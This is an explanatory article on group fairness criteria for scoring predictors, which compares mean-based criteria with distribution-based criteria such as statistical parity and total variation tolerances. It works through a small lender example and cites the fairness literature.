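# Group fairness criteria that compare whole distributions, and total variation and Kolmogorov–Smirnov distances as tolerances

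## Predictors, groups and two kinds of fairness criterion

Group fairness criteria are mathematical conditions that compare how a predictor treats different groups of people, such as women and men or people of different races. They belong to algorithmic fairness, the part of statistics and machine learning that deals with discrimination by automated systems. The field's other family of conditions, individual fairness, compares pairs of people and requires similar treatment for similar people. Group criteria compare summaries of whole groups, and much of the difference among them is in which summary they use. The simplest summary is an average, such as a group's average credit score, and the fullest is a distribution, which records what share of the group gets each score.

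### A lender and its scores

Suppose a lender is reviewing loan applications. For each applicant it has features X, such as income, existing debt and payment history, and it wants to predict a future outcome Y, which is 1 if the applicant would repay on time and 0 if not. A predictor f is a rule that turns the features into a score f(X), here between 0 and 1. A high score means that the lender can expect repayment. The sensitive attribute A records the group an applicant belongs to. *Fair Regression* (Agarwal, Dudík and Wu, 2019) uses this setup, with data in triples (X, A, Y), and leaves open whether A is itself one of the features.

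The lender picks a cutoff and approves everyone whose score reaches it. A group's selection rate is the share of its members who are approved. For a cutoff t and a group a, it is P(f(X) ≥ t | A = a), where the vertical bar means "among people for whom".

The textbook chapter *Classification*, by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, explains that the rule with the lowest expected cost is generally a cutoff on a risk score, and that the costs determine where the cutoff lies. In their credit example, a borrower who defaults costs the lender six times what a good loan earns. If the scores are accurate probabilities of repayment, a loan then breaks even at a score of 6/7, or about 0.86. A lender with thinner margins needs a higher cutoff, and one that can absorb more defaults can use a lower one. The same scores can therefore be used with different cutoffs, without changing the predictor.

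Real scores differ between groups. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan use data published by the US Federal Reserve on 174,047 people, with credit scores from 2003 on a scale from 0 to 100. The outcome is a serious delinquency, such as a payment 90 days late. When they plot a curve of the scores for each group of borrowers (white, Black, Hispanic and Asian), the curves are far apart.

### Describing a group's scores

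The sections below all use a much smaller example, in which the lender's predictor gives only five scores: 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The sensitive attribute has two values, group A and group B. The letter A alone always means the attribute. The table shows the share of each group that gets each score, followed by the running totals.

| Score t | Share of group A | Share of group B | Group A: share scoring t or less | Group B: share scoring t or less |
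|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 30% | 10% | 30% |
| 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 20% | 70% | 60% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 90% | 70% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 30% | 100% | 100% |

Group A bunches in the middle. Group B has most of its members at the two ends.

A group's mean score is the sum of each score multiplied by the share of the group that receives it. For group A, this is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.5. For group B, the shares are 0.3, 0.1, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3, and the mean is also 0.5.

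The last two columns are the groups' cumulative distribution functions, or CDFs. A CDF F takes a value t and returns the share of the group with a score of t or less. Subtracting the share below a cutoff from 100% gives the selection rate, so the CDF determines every selection rate the lender could produce with a cutoff. At the cutoff of 0.86, only a score of 0.9 passes, and everyone else scores 0.7 or less. The CDFs at 0.7 are 90% and 70%, so the lender approves 10% of group A and 30% of group B.

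The quantile function Q takes a rank within the group, a number u between 0 and 1, and returns the smallest score t for which F(t) is at least u. At u = 0.25 the score in group A is 0.3, since only 10% of the group score 0.1 or less while 30% score 0.3 or less. At the same rank in group B the score is 0.1. At u = 0.5 both groups have 0.5, and at u = 0.75 group A has 0.7 and group B has 0.9. CDFs compare groups at the same score, while quantile functions compare them at the same rank. Each can be calculated from the other. Much recent theory uses ranks. Wang, Zhang and Wong (2026), in *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity*, build adjusted predictors that look up a person's rank within their own group and return a new score for that rank.

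Wang and colleagues assume that no single score has positive probability, so that ranks spread evenly from 0 to 1. The example departs from this assumption because 40% of group A score exactly 0.5 and share a rank. The definitions of mean, CDF and quantile function still apply, and the arithmetic is short enough to do by hand. Methods that adjust scores by rank need some way of breaking the ties.

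### Independence

A score is independent of the group if its distribution is the same in every group. Agarwal and colleagues state this in terms of selection rates: P(f(X) ≥ z | A = a) = P(f(X) ≥ z) for every group a and every value z. Each group therefore passes every cutoff at the same rate as the whole population. The textbook definition of independence requires every set of scores, such as {0.3, 0.7}, to have the same probability in each group. For real-valued scores, checking the cutoffs is enough, because the CDF determines the probability of all the other sets.

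Independence also means that learning someone's score doesn't help in guessing their group. The running example fails this condition. Suppose the two groups are equally large and an applicant scores 0.9. For every 10 people from group A with that score there are 30 from group B, so the applicant is from group B with probability 75%. An applicant who scores 0.5 is from group A with probability of about 67%. Under independence, both figures would be 50%. The example fails even though the two groups have the same mean score. Identical distributions have the same mean, and the same value of anything else computed from them, but equal means don't guarantee identical distributions.

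Leaving the sensitive attribute out of the features does not produce independence either. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan point out that many features correlate slightly with group membership, and together they can predict it well. In their example, a visit to one website is weak evidence of a person's gender, but a long browsing history can reveal it with some accuracy. A predictor trained on such features can infer the group even when group membership is not an input. This is one reason why the criteria below evaluate a predictor's scores, regardless of which features it uses.

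### From yes/no decisions to scores

Researchers in educational testing wrote down similar criteria in the 1960s and 1970s. In machine learning, the work described here goes back to Calders, Kamiran and Pechenizkiy (2009). *Building classifiers with independency constraints* proposed two ways to find an accurate model whose predictions are independent of a given binary attribute, and tested them on data. The models were classifiers, which put each person in a class, such as "approve" or "reject", and gave no graded score.

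Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, added a tolerance by defining statistical parity "up to bias ε", which allows the distributions of outcomes in two groups to differ by a total variation distance of at most ε. This distance is the largest difference between the groups in the probability of any set of outcomes. The outcome can be something other than yes or no, such as which of several credit card offers a person sees. Dwork and colleagues did not think parity was enough by itself. They gave examples in which parity holds but individuals still get blatantly unfair results, and their main proposal was a form of individual fairness.

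For yes/no decisions, it hardly matters whether a criterion compares averages or distributions, because the average determines the whole distribution. If 30% of a group get a yes, then 70% get a no, and the average decision, counting yes as 1 and no as 0, is 0.3. When the output can take more than two values, two groups can have the same average but very different distributions, as groups A and B do.

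This became a practical matter because people who make decisions often want scores. Agarwal and colleagues give the examples of hiring, lending and college admissions, where staff use an estimate, such as a risk of default, to make their own decisions. Practitioners often resist tools that output only a yes or no, because such tools limit their autonomy. Several research teams had worked on fairness for real-valued predictions before 2019, but most settled for a limited form of independence, such as zero correlation between score and group. According to Agarwal and colleagues, those who aimed at full independence had no efficient algorithms or statistical guarantees. *Fair Regression* supplied both, for a wide range of models and losses.

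Jiang, Pacchiano and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Fair Classification*, reached the same criterion starting from classification. They observed that a classifier with equal selection rates at one cutoff may have unequal rates at another, and that the usual shortcut of equalising the groups' mean scores is weaker than independence. So they required the score itself to be independent of the group, and called this "strong demographic parity".

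### Four kinds of criterion

Li, Park and Dao Duc (2026), in *Wasserstein Projection Distance for Fairness Testing of Regression Models*, sort fairness criteria for real-valued predictions by two distinctions. A criterion compares either the groups' averages, which they call "expectation-based", or the groups' whole distributions, and it requires either an exact match or a match within a tolerance.

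The scheme is compact because it leaves open which quantity the criterion compares. Li and colleagues write this quantity as d(Y, f(X)). If d is the score f(X), Y plays no part and the criterion is about who gets high scores. If d is the absolute error |Y − f(X)|, the criterion is about whom the predictor gets wrong, and by how much. An applicant with a score of 0.7 has an error of 0.3 if they repay and 0.7 if they default. The table gives one criterion for each combination.

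| | Exact | Within a tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| **Mean-based** | Equal mean: the average of d is the same in both groups, with d = f(X) | Bounded group loss: the average of d in each group is at most that group's limit ε, with d = a loss such as squared error |
| **Distribution-based** | Statistical parity: d has the same distribution in both groups, with d = f(X) | Total variation fairness: the distance between the groups' distributions of d is at most ε, with d = f(X) |

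Each exact criterion has a counterpart that uses the error in place of the score. Accuracy parity requires groups to have equal average error, and error parity requires them to have equal distributions of error. *Error Parity Fairness* (Gursoy and Kakadiaris, 2022) introduced error parity and a statistical test for it. The criterion in the bottom right cell can also use a distance other than total variation, usually the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is the largest vertical gap between two groups' CDFs.

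Li and colleagues define the criterion in the top left cell by requiring a function φ to have an expected value of zero. The function equals d/p₁ for members of the first group and −d/p₀ for members of the second, where p₁ and p₀ are the groups' shares of the population. Dividing by a group's share turns its contribution to the expected value into the group's average of d, so the condition requires the two groups to have equal averages.

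The top right cell holds bounded group loss, from Agarwal and colleagues, which limits each group's average loss separately, not the gap between the two averages. With a limit of 0.2 for both groups, a predictor passes if its average loss is 0.19 in one group and 0.01 in the other. Agarwal and colleagues intend this, because a predictor can satisfy a rule of equal losses by doing worse on the group that is easy to predict, and an upper limit gives no reason to do that. Li and colleagues describe the exact case as a special case of the one in this cell, obtained by putting φ into the tolerance formula and setting ε to zero. Taken literally, this only ensures that the first group's average is no higher than the second's, so equality requires imposing the condition in both directions.

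In the bottom row, setting ε = 0 does give exact parity. As Chzhen and Schreuder (2020) note in *A minimax framework for quantifying risk-fairness trade-off in regression*, total variation and Kolmogorov–Smirnov distances are metrics, so they are zero only between identical distributions. The inequality must be "at most ε", because no predictor can satisfy Li and colleagues' "less than ε" when ε = 0.

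Some well-known criteria do not fit naturally in the table. Separation, for example, compares only people with the same outcome. Among applicants who would repay, the scores should have the same distribution in every group, and the same should hold among those who would default. One could apply a distribution-based criterion to each of these subsets, but the four definitions condition only on group.

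The lender's predictor satisfies the equal mean criterion, because the mean score is 0.5 in both groups. It fails statistical parity, because the two CDFs differ at four of the five scores. Whether it is fair within a tolerance depends on the distance and on ε. Bounded group loss cannot be checked, because the table of scores does not include who repaid. Li and colleagues set out all four cells and develop their test for the mean-based ones. They acknowledge that averages may miss some disparities between distributions, but consider them easier to interpret and more widely used.

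## Criteria that compare averages, and what they miss

Four mean-based criteria are commonly used for predictors that give scores. Each averages the scores, the signed errors, or the absolute errors. Each suits a particular kind of harm, and each can hold even when the groups' distributions are far apart.

### The four criteria

Equal mean prediction requires the average score, E[f(X) | A = a], to be the same for every group a. Calders, Karim and colleagues (2013) were the first to fit linear regressions under constraints that control the effect of an attribute such as gender, including a constraint on the mean prediction. They tried their method on crime prediction, where past data may carry racial or gender bias. The method could also set aside the part of a gap between groups that other, legitimate attributes explain. Fitzsimons, Al Ali and colleagues (2018), in *A General Framework for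 Fair Regression*, applied the same criterion to decision trees and random forests, calling it "group fairness in expectation". They considered bounding the gap between the groups' whole distributions, but thought this requirement was so strong that it could keep a model from fitting the data properly.

The criterion protects a group from getting lower scores on average. This matters most when the score is itself the benefit or the burden. For example, if the score is a price, the group's average price determines how much the group pays in total.

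Equal mean error requires E[f(X) − Y | A = a] to be the same in every group. Berk, Heidari and colleagues (2017), in *A Convex Framework for Fair Regression*, credit this criterion to Calders and colleagues too, under the name "balanced residuals" (a residual is the gap between a prediction and the outcome). The criterion protects a group from predictions that are systematically too low or too high.

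In several US health insurance markets, insurers' payments depend on a formula that predicts what each enrollee will cost. Zink and Rose (2019), in *Fair Regression for Health Care Spending*, suppose that people with mental health or substance use disorders cost $10,000 a year on average, while the formula predicts $8,000. Insurers would then lose an average of $2,000 per person in this group, so they would have a reason to design plans that such people will not choose. Because the group really does cost more, Zink and Rose argue that forcing its mean prediction to be similar to other enrollees' would be unfair to everyone.

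Errors with opposite signs cancel in this average. A formula that overpays by $5,000 for half of a group and underpays by $5,000 for the other half has a mean error of zero. Accuracy parity avoids this by squaring the errors before averaging them, and requires E[(Y − f(X))² | A = a] to be the same in every group. *Understanding and Mitigating Accuracy Disparity in Regression* (Chi, Tian and colleagues, 2021) studied it for numerical predictions, after earlier work had mostly dealt with yes/no classifiers. Accuracy parity protects a group from a predictor that works less well for its members, but it still compares averages. Suppose a spending formula is off by $1,000 for everyone in one group, while in another it is off by $10,000 for one person in 100 and exactly right for the rest. The mean squared error is one million in both groups, so the formula satisfies accuracy parity.

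Bounded group loss limits each group's average loss. It holds at level ζ if E[ℓ(Y, f(X)) | A = a] ≤ ζ for every group a, where ℓ is a loss such as squared error. Agarwal and colleagues had in mind services such as speech and face recognition, which should work acceptably for everyone. *Fairness in Machine Learning*, a guide that accompanies the open-source toolkit Fairlearn, similarly associates bounded group loss mainly with harms from poor service, and statistical parity with harms in how opportunities or resources are allocated.

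The lender's example shows how the four criteria can disagree. Suppose the scores are accurate, so in each group 10% of the people who score 0.1 repay, 30% of those who score 0.3 repay, and so on. Someone with score s then has an expected squared error of s(1 − s), which is 0.25 at a score of 0.5 and 0.09 at 0.1 or 0.9. Group A has more people with scores near 0.5, where repayment is hard to predict.

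| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Mean error | 0 | 0 |
| Mean squared error | 0.202 | 0.146 |
| Share approved at a cutoff of 0.9 | 10% | 30% |

The predictor satisfies equal mean prediction and equal mean error but fails accuracy parity. It satisfies bounded group loss at ζ = 0.21 but not at ζ = 0.2, because group A's loss is 0.202. If the scores already make full use of the features, no other predictor with the same features can lower that loss. Agarwal and colleagues suggest treating such a failure as a sign that the lender needs more data on that group or more informative features.

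### Yes/no decisions and graded scores

None of the criteria above would flag the last row of the table. This problem doesn't arise for yes/no decisions, because the average decision is the approval rate, which determines the whole distribution. Equal means and statistical parity are then the same condition. Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics* gives equal average decisions as an equivalent definition of parity for yes/no classifiers, and in the AIF360 toolkit, "mean difference" is another name for the statistical parity difference.

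With a third possible score, two groups can have equal means but different distributions. For example, if the scores are 0, 0.5 and 1, and everyone in one group gets 0.5 while the other group splits evenly between 0 and 1, both means are 0.5. In general, with k possible scores, k − 1 of a group's shares can vary freely, because the shares have to add up to 100%. Requiring its mean to equal the other group's removes one of these degrees of freedom. With two scores none remain, so the distributions must match, but with the lender's five scores three remain.

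The lender's selection rates show where the difference goes.

| Cutoff | Group A approved | Group B approved | Gap (A − B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 90% | 70% | +20 points |
| 0.5 | 70% | 60% | +10 points |
| 0.7 | 30% | 40% | −10 points |
| 0.9 | 10% | 30% | −20 points |

Everyone has a score of at least 0.1, and each cutoff that a person passes adds another 0.2. A group's mean score is therefore 0.1 plus 0.2 times the sum of its four selection rates. The rates add up to 200% in both groups, so the means are equal. Group A has higher selection rates at lenient cutoffs and group B at strict ones, and these differences cancel in the mean. But the lender uses one cutoff at a time. At 0.9 it approves group A at a third of group B's rate, far below the four-fifths threshold in a US guideline on hiring.

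Han, Jiang and colleagues (2023) proved in *Retiring ΔDP* that the gap in mean scores is never larger than the average gap in selection rates over all cutoffs from 0 to 1. The mean gap can be much smaller, as in the lender's example, where it is 0 and the average selection-rate gap is 12 percentage points.

Han and colleagues also trained a neural network on US survey data about employment, with a penalty on the difference between men's and women's mean scores. The means came out almost the same, but the two distributions of scores still had visibly different shapes. In an unadjusted model, a gap in means may at least warn that the distributions differ. Training a model to close that gap can remove the warning while leaving much of the difference. They propose replacing the mean gap with the area between the groups' distribution curves.

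### Why a longer checklist is not enough

One fix is to compare more than the mean. *Decomposing Direct and Indirect Biases in Linear Models* (2025) splits a linear model's unfairness into the gap in mean predictions between groups and the gap in variance, so a check on means covers only the first part. Checking variances would detect the difference in the lender's example, where group A has a variance of 0.048 and group B has 0.104.

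Comparing variances as well as means would not always reveal a difference in approval rates. If 15% of a group C score 0.1, 70% score 0.5 and 15% score 0.9, the group has the same mean (0.5) and variance (0.048) as group A. Yet at a cutoff of 0.7 the lender approves 30% of group A and 15% of group C.

Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, proved that no finite list of such checks is enough in general. They write each criterion as a comparison of two averages. A test function c gives every person a number, and the criterion holds if E[c(X) | A = a] − E[c(X) | A = b] = 0. For equal selection rates, c(X) is 1 if the lender approves the person and 0 otherwise. For equal mean prediction, c(X) is the person's score.

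Next, they treat the difference between the groups as a vector. In the lender's example, subtracting group B's shares from group A's gives (−0.2, 0.1, 0.2, 0.1, −0.2), with one entry per score. A test function on the scores is also a list of five numbers, and the gap it detects is the dot product of the two lists, which is the sum of their entry-by-entry products. The equal-means criterion uses the test function (0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9). The products are −0.02, 0.03, 0.10, 0.07 and −0.18, which add up to zero. Geometrically, the two vectors are at right angles, and a criterion cannot detect a difference at right angles to its test function.

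Real applicants have features with far more than five possible values, so the full argument needs a kernel, a function that measures how similar two people are. A kernel turns each person into a vector, often with infinitely many entries, and averaging over a group gives one vector for the group. Matsui Smola and Smola assume a "characteristic" kernel, meaning that two groups have the same average vector only if their distributions are identical. They write δ for the difference between the two groups' average vectors and call its length the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. The MMD is also the largest difference between the two groups' average values of any test function of length 1 or less.

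If all m criteria on a checklist hold, δ is at right angles to every one of them. If the groups' distributions differ, δ is not zero, so δ scaled to length 1 can serve as a new criterion. It is at right angles to everything on the checklist, and the gap between the groups on it equals the MMD. If this criterion is added to the checklist, then by the same theorem any two groups that satisfy the longer list and still differ will violate some further criterion.

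A lemma in the paper's appendix shows that such groups can always be built. The construction takes one group's distribution, picks m + 2 separate regions of it, and raises the probability of some regions while lowering that of others. The total probability and each of the m averages must stay the same, which gives m + 1 equations for m + 2 unknown adjustments. Such a system always has a nonzero solution. Group C is an example with m = 3. It matches group A on the mean, the mean square and the mean cube of the score, and the five adjustments are +5, −20, +30, −20 and +5 percentage points.

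In practice, criteria hold only within a tolerance. Suppose each of the m criteria shows a gap of at most ε, and their vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. By Pythagoras' theorem, the part of δ that the checklist detects has squared length at most mε², so the rest has squared length at least MMD² − mε². If the MMD is larger than √m × ε, some criterion outside the checklist therefore detects a difference. With four criteria and a tolerance of 0.05, the threshold is 0.1. If the MMD is 0.15, the undetected gap is at least √(0.0225 − 0.01), or about 0.11, more than twice the tolerance. When criteria overlap, as selection rates at neighbouring cutoffs do, the MMD must be larger for this argument to guarantee a violation outside the checklist.

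The lemma behind the theorem requires data that can take infinitely many values. With only five possible scores, four well-chosen averages determine the share of a group at each score, so a checklist of four is complete. The theorem also covers only criteria that compare groups, so it does not apply to bounded group loss, which limits each group's loss separately.

In the main theorem, δ measures the difference between the groups' data, not between their scores. If a lender gives everyone the same score, no comparison of scores can find a difference between the groups. But if the groups have different average incomes, δ is not zero, and a criterion such as equal average income fails. Matsui Smola and Smola count this as a violation and conclude that a finite checklist never certifies fairness. They also acknowledge that whether a difference matters for a decision depends on the application.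 Their conclusion is therefore weaker for someone who cares only about what the predictor does than for someone who thinks fairness requires identical data.

The argument also applies to the scores alone, where it bears directly on the choice between averages and distributions. If a score can take infinitely many values, equal selection rates at finitely many cutoffs do not establish that the score is independent of the group. Statistical parity does establish this, because it requires equal selection rates at every cutoff.

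Matsui Smola and Smola worked out the best possible m criteria for a dataset, which follow the directions in which the pooled data vary most. On COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants, the difference between groups that remained after two such criteria was too small to measure. But these criteria come from the data and need not resemble the ones auditors normally use.

### The case for averages

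Some harms depend on an average. In the insurance example, an insurer that covers many people with mental health disorders gains or loses according to the group's average error. The spread of errors within the group makes little difference to the insurer's total, so equal mean error is close to the right criterion. A lender with a cutoff differs because its decision on each applicant depends on whether that applicant is above or below the cutoff.

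Matsui Smola and Smola point out that matching a finite list of averages is enough for a limited class of criteria. If two groups have the same average for every feature, such as income and debt, then every score that is a weighted sum of those features has the same mean in both groups.

Criteria that compare averages are also easier to explain than distances between distributions. Most readers will understand "Women's predicted grades are 0.4 points higher on average" immediately. A constraint on means is also easy to build into a model. Fitzsimons and colleagues enforce it in a trained decision tree by shifting the prediction at each leaf (an end point of the tree) in proportion to the difference between the shares of each group that reach that leaf, which adds almost no computation. In Zink and Rose's work on insurance, methods that penalise or constrain a group's average error improved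 group fairness by as much as 98% in one comparison, while reducing overall fit by 4%.

Comparing means also takes less data. If the lender sampled 100 people from each group, the estimated gap in mean scores would have a standard error of about 0.04. Comparing whole distributions requires allowing for chance gaps at every cutoff at once, so it takes a larger sample to reach equally firm conclusions. Workable tests of equal means also exist, including the one by Li and colleagues.

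Another advantage of bounded group loss over criteria that demand equality, including the distribution-based ones, is that it gives no reason to make one group worse off just to match another. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) call this "levelling down" in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*. The lender could easily level down group B. Its mean squared error is 0.202 for group A and 0.146 for group B. If it ignored the applications of about 54% of group B, chosen at random, and gave each of those applicants a score of 0.5, group B's error would also rise to 0.202. Accuracy parity would then hold, and the means would still be equal. Nobody in group A would be better off, and at a cutoff of 0.9 group B's approval rate would fall from 30% to about 14%.

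The original predictor already meets a ceiling of 0.21, so nothing needs to change. Mittelstadt and colleagues recommend constraints of the same form, which they call minimum rate constraints and which set a minimum acceptable level for each group and require raising the groups that fall short. They object to losses for the better-off group only when those losses do nothing for the others. In medicine, levelling down can mean missing more cancers in one group to match the rate at which the system misses them in another.

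The same ceiling ζ can be easy for one group to meet and impossible for another. With the lender's features, group A can't meet a ceiling of 0.2, while group B meets it easily. Some later methods therefore judge each group against what is achievable for it. Minimax group regret compares each group's loss with the lowest loss possible for that group. If the lender's scores make full use of the features, the regret is zero in both groups, even though group A's loss is higher. *Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026) instead maximises the worst-off group's improvement over a baseline, relative to the best result possible for that group.

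## Statistical parity

A score satisfies statistical parity if its distribution is the same in every group. Formally, the score f(X) must be independent of the sensitive attribute A, which means that P(f(X) ∈ S | A = a) = P(f(X) ∈ S) for every group a and every set S of scores.

### Four equivalent conditions

Independence is one of four conditions that amount to the same thing:

1. Independence: every set of scores has the same probability in each group.
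2. Equal CDFs: for every value t, the same share of each group scores t or less.
3. Equal selection rates: for every cutoff t, the same share of each group scores t or more.
4. Equal quantiles: at every rank u between 0 and 1, the groups have the same score.

Condition 1 gives condition 2 directly, because "all scores of t or less" is one of the sets S.

Condition 2 implies condition 3 because the selection rate depends only on the share of scores below the cutoff t, which the CDF determines. In the lender's example, no scores lie between 0.5 and 0.7, so the share below 0.7 is the CDF at 0.5. In general, the share below t is the value the CDF approaches as the score rises towards t, so groups with the same CDF have the same selection rate.

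Condition 3 implies condition 1, which can be shown by subtracting the selection rates at two cutoffs. The rate at 0.5 minus the rate at 0.7 is the share of people who score exactly 0.5, and the probability of any set of the lender's five scores is a sum of such shares. When a score can take any value, the subtraction gives the probability of an interval. By a standard theorem, two distributions that agree on all intervals agree on every set that has a probability. This is why Agarwal and colleagues can state parity in terms of cutoffs, which their algorithms can handle.

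Conditions 2 and 4 are equivalent because the CDF and the quantile function determine each other. The definition of Q(u) uses only the CDF, so equal CDFs give equal quantiles. Conversely, Q(u) is at most t exactly when u is at most F(t), so F(t) is the highest rank whose score is t or less. In group A, the highest rank with a score of 0.5 or less is 0.7, so F(0.5) is 0.7. The equivalence holds even when many people share a score.

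If the score is independent of group, anything the lender calculates from the score alone also satisfies parity. For example, if a fixed formula turns scores into interest rates, the interest rates have the same distribution in every group. This is no longer guaranteed if loan officers combine the score with something else, such as the applicant's address. Parity can also be checked on a plot of quantiles. *Mitigating Discrimination in Insurance with Wasserstein Barycenters* (2023) plots one group's score quantiles against the other's, and parity holds if the line follows the diagonal. In the lender's example, the points at ranks 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 are (0.3, 0.1), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.7, 0.9), and only the middle one is on the diagonal.

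### One cutoff and every cutoff

Jiang and colleagues use "strong demographic parity" to mean that approval rates are equal across groups at every cutoff, not only the one in use. Groups can have equal approval rates at one cutoff and unequal rates at another.

The lender could, for example, approve 30% of each group by using a cutoff of 0.7 for group A and 0.9 for group B. If it then lowers both cutoffs by one step, it approves 70% of group A and 40% of group B. If it raises both by one step instead, it approves 10% of group A and nobody in group B. The two score distributions still differ just as much, and the approval rates matched only for the original pair of cutoffs. Conversely, *Classification* warns that a score that satisfies parity can lose it if the lender uses different cutoffs for different groups.

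A predictor can also satisfy parity at a single shared cutoff by accident. Suppose two groups have continuous score distributions that differ but have the same mean. Because the means are equal, the signed area between the two CDFs is zero, so the CDFs must cross. The groups' selection rates are equal at the crossing point, so the predictor passes a parity check at that cutoff, however different the distributions are.

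Cutoffs move in practice. *AdapFair* (2024), which proposes a method of adjusting data before training, notes that a small change can reverse the decision for many people near the cutoff, and that a cutoff that gives parity in one dataset may not do so in another.

Jiang and colleagues measure how far a score is from strong demographic parity by averaging the gap in selection rates over all cutoffs from 0 to 1. This average is zero only under exact parity, because CDFs that differ at some score also differ over a short stretch just above it, which adds to the average. *Testing Fairness with Utility Tradeoffs* (2025) considers exact parity almost always unachievable when the decisions must also be useful, and proposes a relaxed version.

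### Parity among people with the same outcome

Statistical parity does not depend on the outcome Y. The lender might reply that people who would repay have a better claim to a loan than people who would default, and that a fair criterion compares the groups within each of these sets, as separation does.

At a single cutoff, separation becomes equalized odds, which requires each group to have the same true positive rate (here, the share of repayers whom the lender approves) and the same false positive rate (the share of defaulters whom it approves). The four equivalent conditions also apply within each outcome, so separation is the same as equalized odds at every cutoff.

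If the lender's scores are accurate probabilities, half of each group repays, and the rates are as follows.

| Cutoff | Repayers approved, group A | Repayers approved, group B | Defaulters approved, group A | Defaulters approved, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 98% | 94% | 82% | 46% |
| 0.5 | 86% | 88% | 54% | 32% |
| 0.7 | 46% | 68% | 14% | 12% |
| 0.9 | 18% | 54% | 2% | 6% |

At a cutoff of 0.5, repayers in both groups have nearly the same chance of getting a loan. At 0.9, a repayer in group B is three times as likely to get one as a repayer in group A.

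Kwegyir-Aggrey, Cooper and colleagues (2022), in *Repairing Regressors for Fair Binary Classification at Any Decision Threshold*, cover the conditional and unconditional forms with one definition, called "distributional parity". They choose a rate γ, which can be the selection rate, the true positive rate or the false positive rate, and average the gap between groups over all cutoffs to get U = E|γ_a(τ) − γ_b(τ)|, where the cutoff τ is uniform between 0 and 1. Distributional parity holds when U is zero. With the selection rate, this is statistical parity. With the true positive rate, it requires repayers' scores to have the same distribution in every group. Equalized odds holds at every cutoff when the averages for the true and false positive rates sum to zero. For the lender, the average gap is 12.8 percentage points in both the true and false positive rates, slightly more than the 12 points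 in selection rates.

Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues wanted the more general version because earlier work on fairness at all cutoffs had dealt only with statistical parity, which they describe as often trivial to satisfy. For instance, a lender who gives everyone the same score satisfies it.

### Equal numbers, wrong people

Statistical parity restricts what share of each group gets each score, but not which members get it. Dwork and colleagues gave three counterexamples that rely on this.

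In the first case, nobody intends any harm. Suppose that the culture of a protected group steers its most talented students into science and engineering and the less talented into finance, while the reverse happens in the rest of the population. An organisation that wants talented people and doesn't know this may select for economics. It can take the same share of each group and still choose the wrong members of the protected group. The mistake comes from ignoring group membership, so removing the sensitive attribute from the data would not prevent it.

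The second example is a self-fulfilling prophecy, in which a firm deliberately selects unqualified members of a group so that their poor results will justify discrimination later. Suppose, for example, that the lender keeps its accurate scores for group A but gives each member of group B a score drawn at random from group A's distribution. Parity now holds at every cutoff. With a cutoff of 0.9, the lender approves 10% of each group, and 90% of the approved borrowers in group A repay. Only 50% of those in group B do, because their scores are unrelated to whether they would repay. The loan records will then make group B look like the worse risk, although half of each group would repay.

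*Classification* gives a version in which a company hires from two groups at the same rate, but carefully from one and carelessly from the other. This can happen without malice if the company has hired mostly from the first group in the past and so has more data on it. The lottery violates separation, because the lender approves 18% of repayers and 2% of defaulters in group A but 10% of both in group B.

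The third example shows that parity for a group does not imply parity for parts of it, which an advertiser can exploit. Dwork and colleagues imagine a protected set of people with HIV and an advertiser who wants to avoid people with AIDS. Suppose 10 of 100 people with HIV have AIDS. The advertiser puts those 10 people in a category with 100 of 1,000 people without HIV. The category contains 10% of both groups, so parity holds. By refusing to deal with anyone in the category, the advertiser excludes everyone with AIDS and loses a tenth of its customers without HIV.

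A supporter of parity can accept all three examples and still hold that parity is necessary for fairness, because the examples show only that it is not sufficient. In their proposal for "fair affirmative action", Dwork and colleagues themselves require both parity and similar treatment of similar people within each group.

### Unequal base rates

A more basic objection is that parity can be the wrong target even when the lender chooses carefully. A group's base rate is the share of its members with the outcome in question, here repayment. Suppose the base rate is 50% in one group and 30% in another. A lender who approves 80% of repayers and 20% of defaulters in both groups satisfies equalized odds but approves 50% of the first group (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) and 38% of the second (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7).

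The gap in approval rates is the difference between the true and false positive rates multiplied by the difference between the base rates, or 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. It can be zero only if the base rates are equal or the lender approves repayers and defaulters at the same rate. If the lender does so at every cutoff, the score contains no information about repayment. *Classification* proves this in general for outcomes with two values, and notes that parity and separation can hold together when there are more than two.

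Parity also conflicts with accurate probabilities when groups repay at different rates. If 70% of the people who score 0.7 repay in each group, and likewise for every other score, then each group's repayment rate equals its mean score. Equal score distributions would then imply equal repayment rates. If the groups' repayment rates are 50% and 30%, a score that satisfies parity must give inaccurate probabilities for at least one group.

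In *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews*, Yeom and Tschantz (2018) give the example that requiring parity between men and women when predicting physical strength could make the predictions useless. They also prove a limit for yes/no decisions under parity. Even someone who knew exactly who would repay could decide correctly for at most 90% of people, averaged over the two groups above, because parity forces an average error rate of at least half the 20-point gap.

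Groups with equal acceptance rates can still have different error rates. In *Classification*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan set a separate credit score cutoff for each racial group in the Federal Reserve data so that acceptance rates were equal. Among people who later fell seriously behind on payments, the share accepted was more than three times as high in the Black group as in the Asian group.

This objection rests on the premises that the recorded outcome measures what the decision is about and that a difference in the outcome justifies a difference in selection. The two main replies each reject one of these premises.

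### When the outcome data are biased

Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, distinguish the construct, the observation and the decision in a prediction task. The construct is the quality that should determine the decision, such as an applicant's potential to do well at college. The observation is what someone can measure, such as a grade or a survey answer. Nobody sees the construct directly, so any claim about how it relates to the observations is an assumption. Friedler and colleagues describe two opposite assumptions, which they call worldviews. "What you see is what you get" holds that the observations reflect the construct almost exactly. "We're all equal" holds that the groups are similar in the construct, even if their observations differ.

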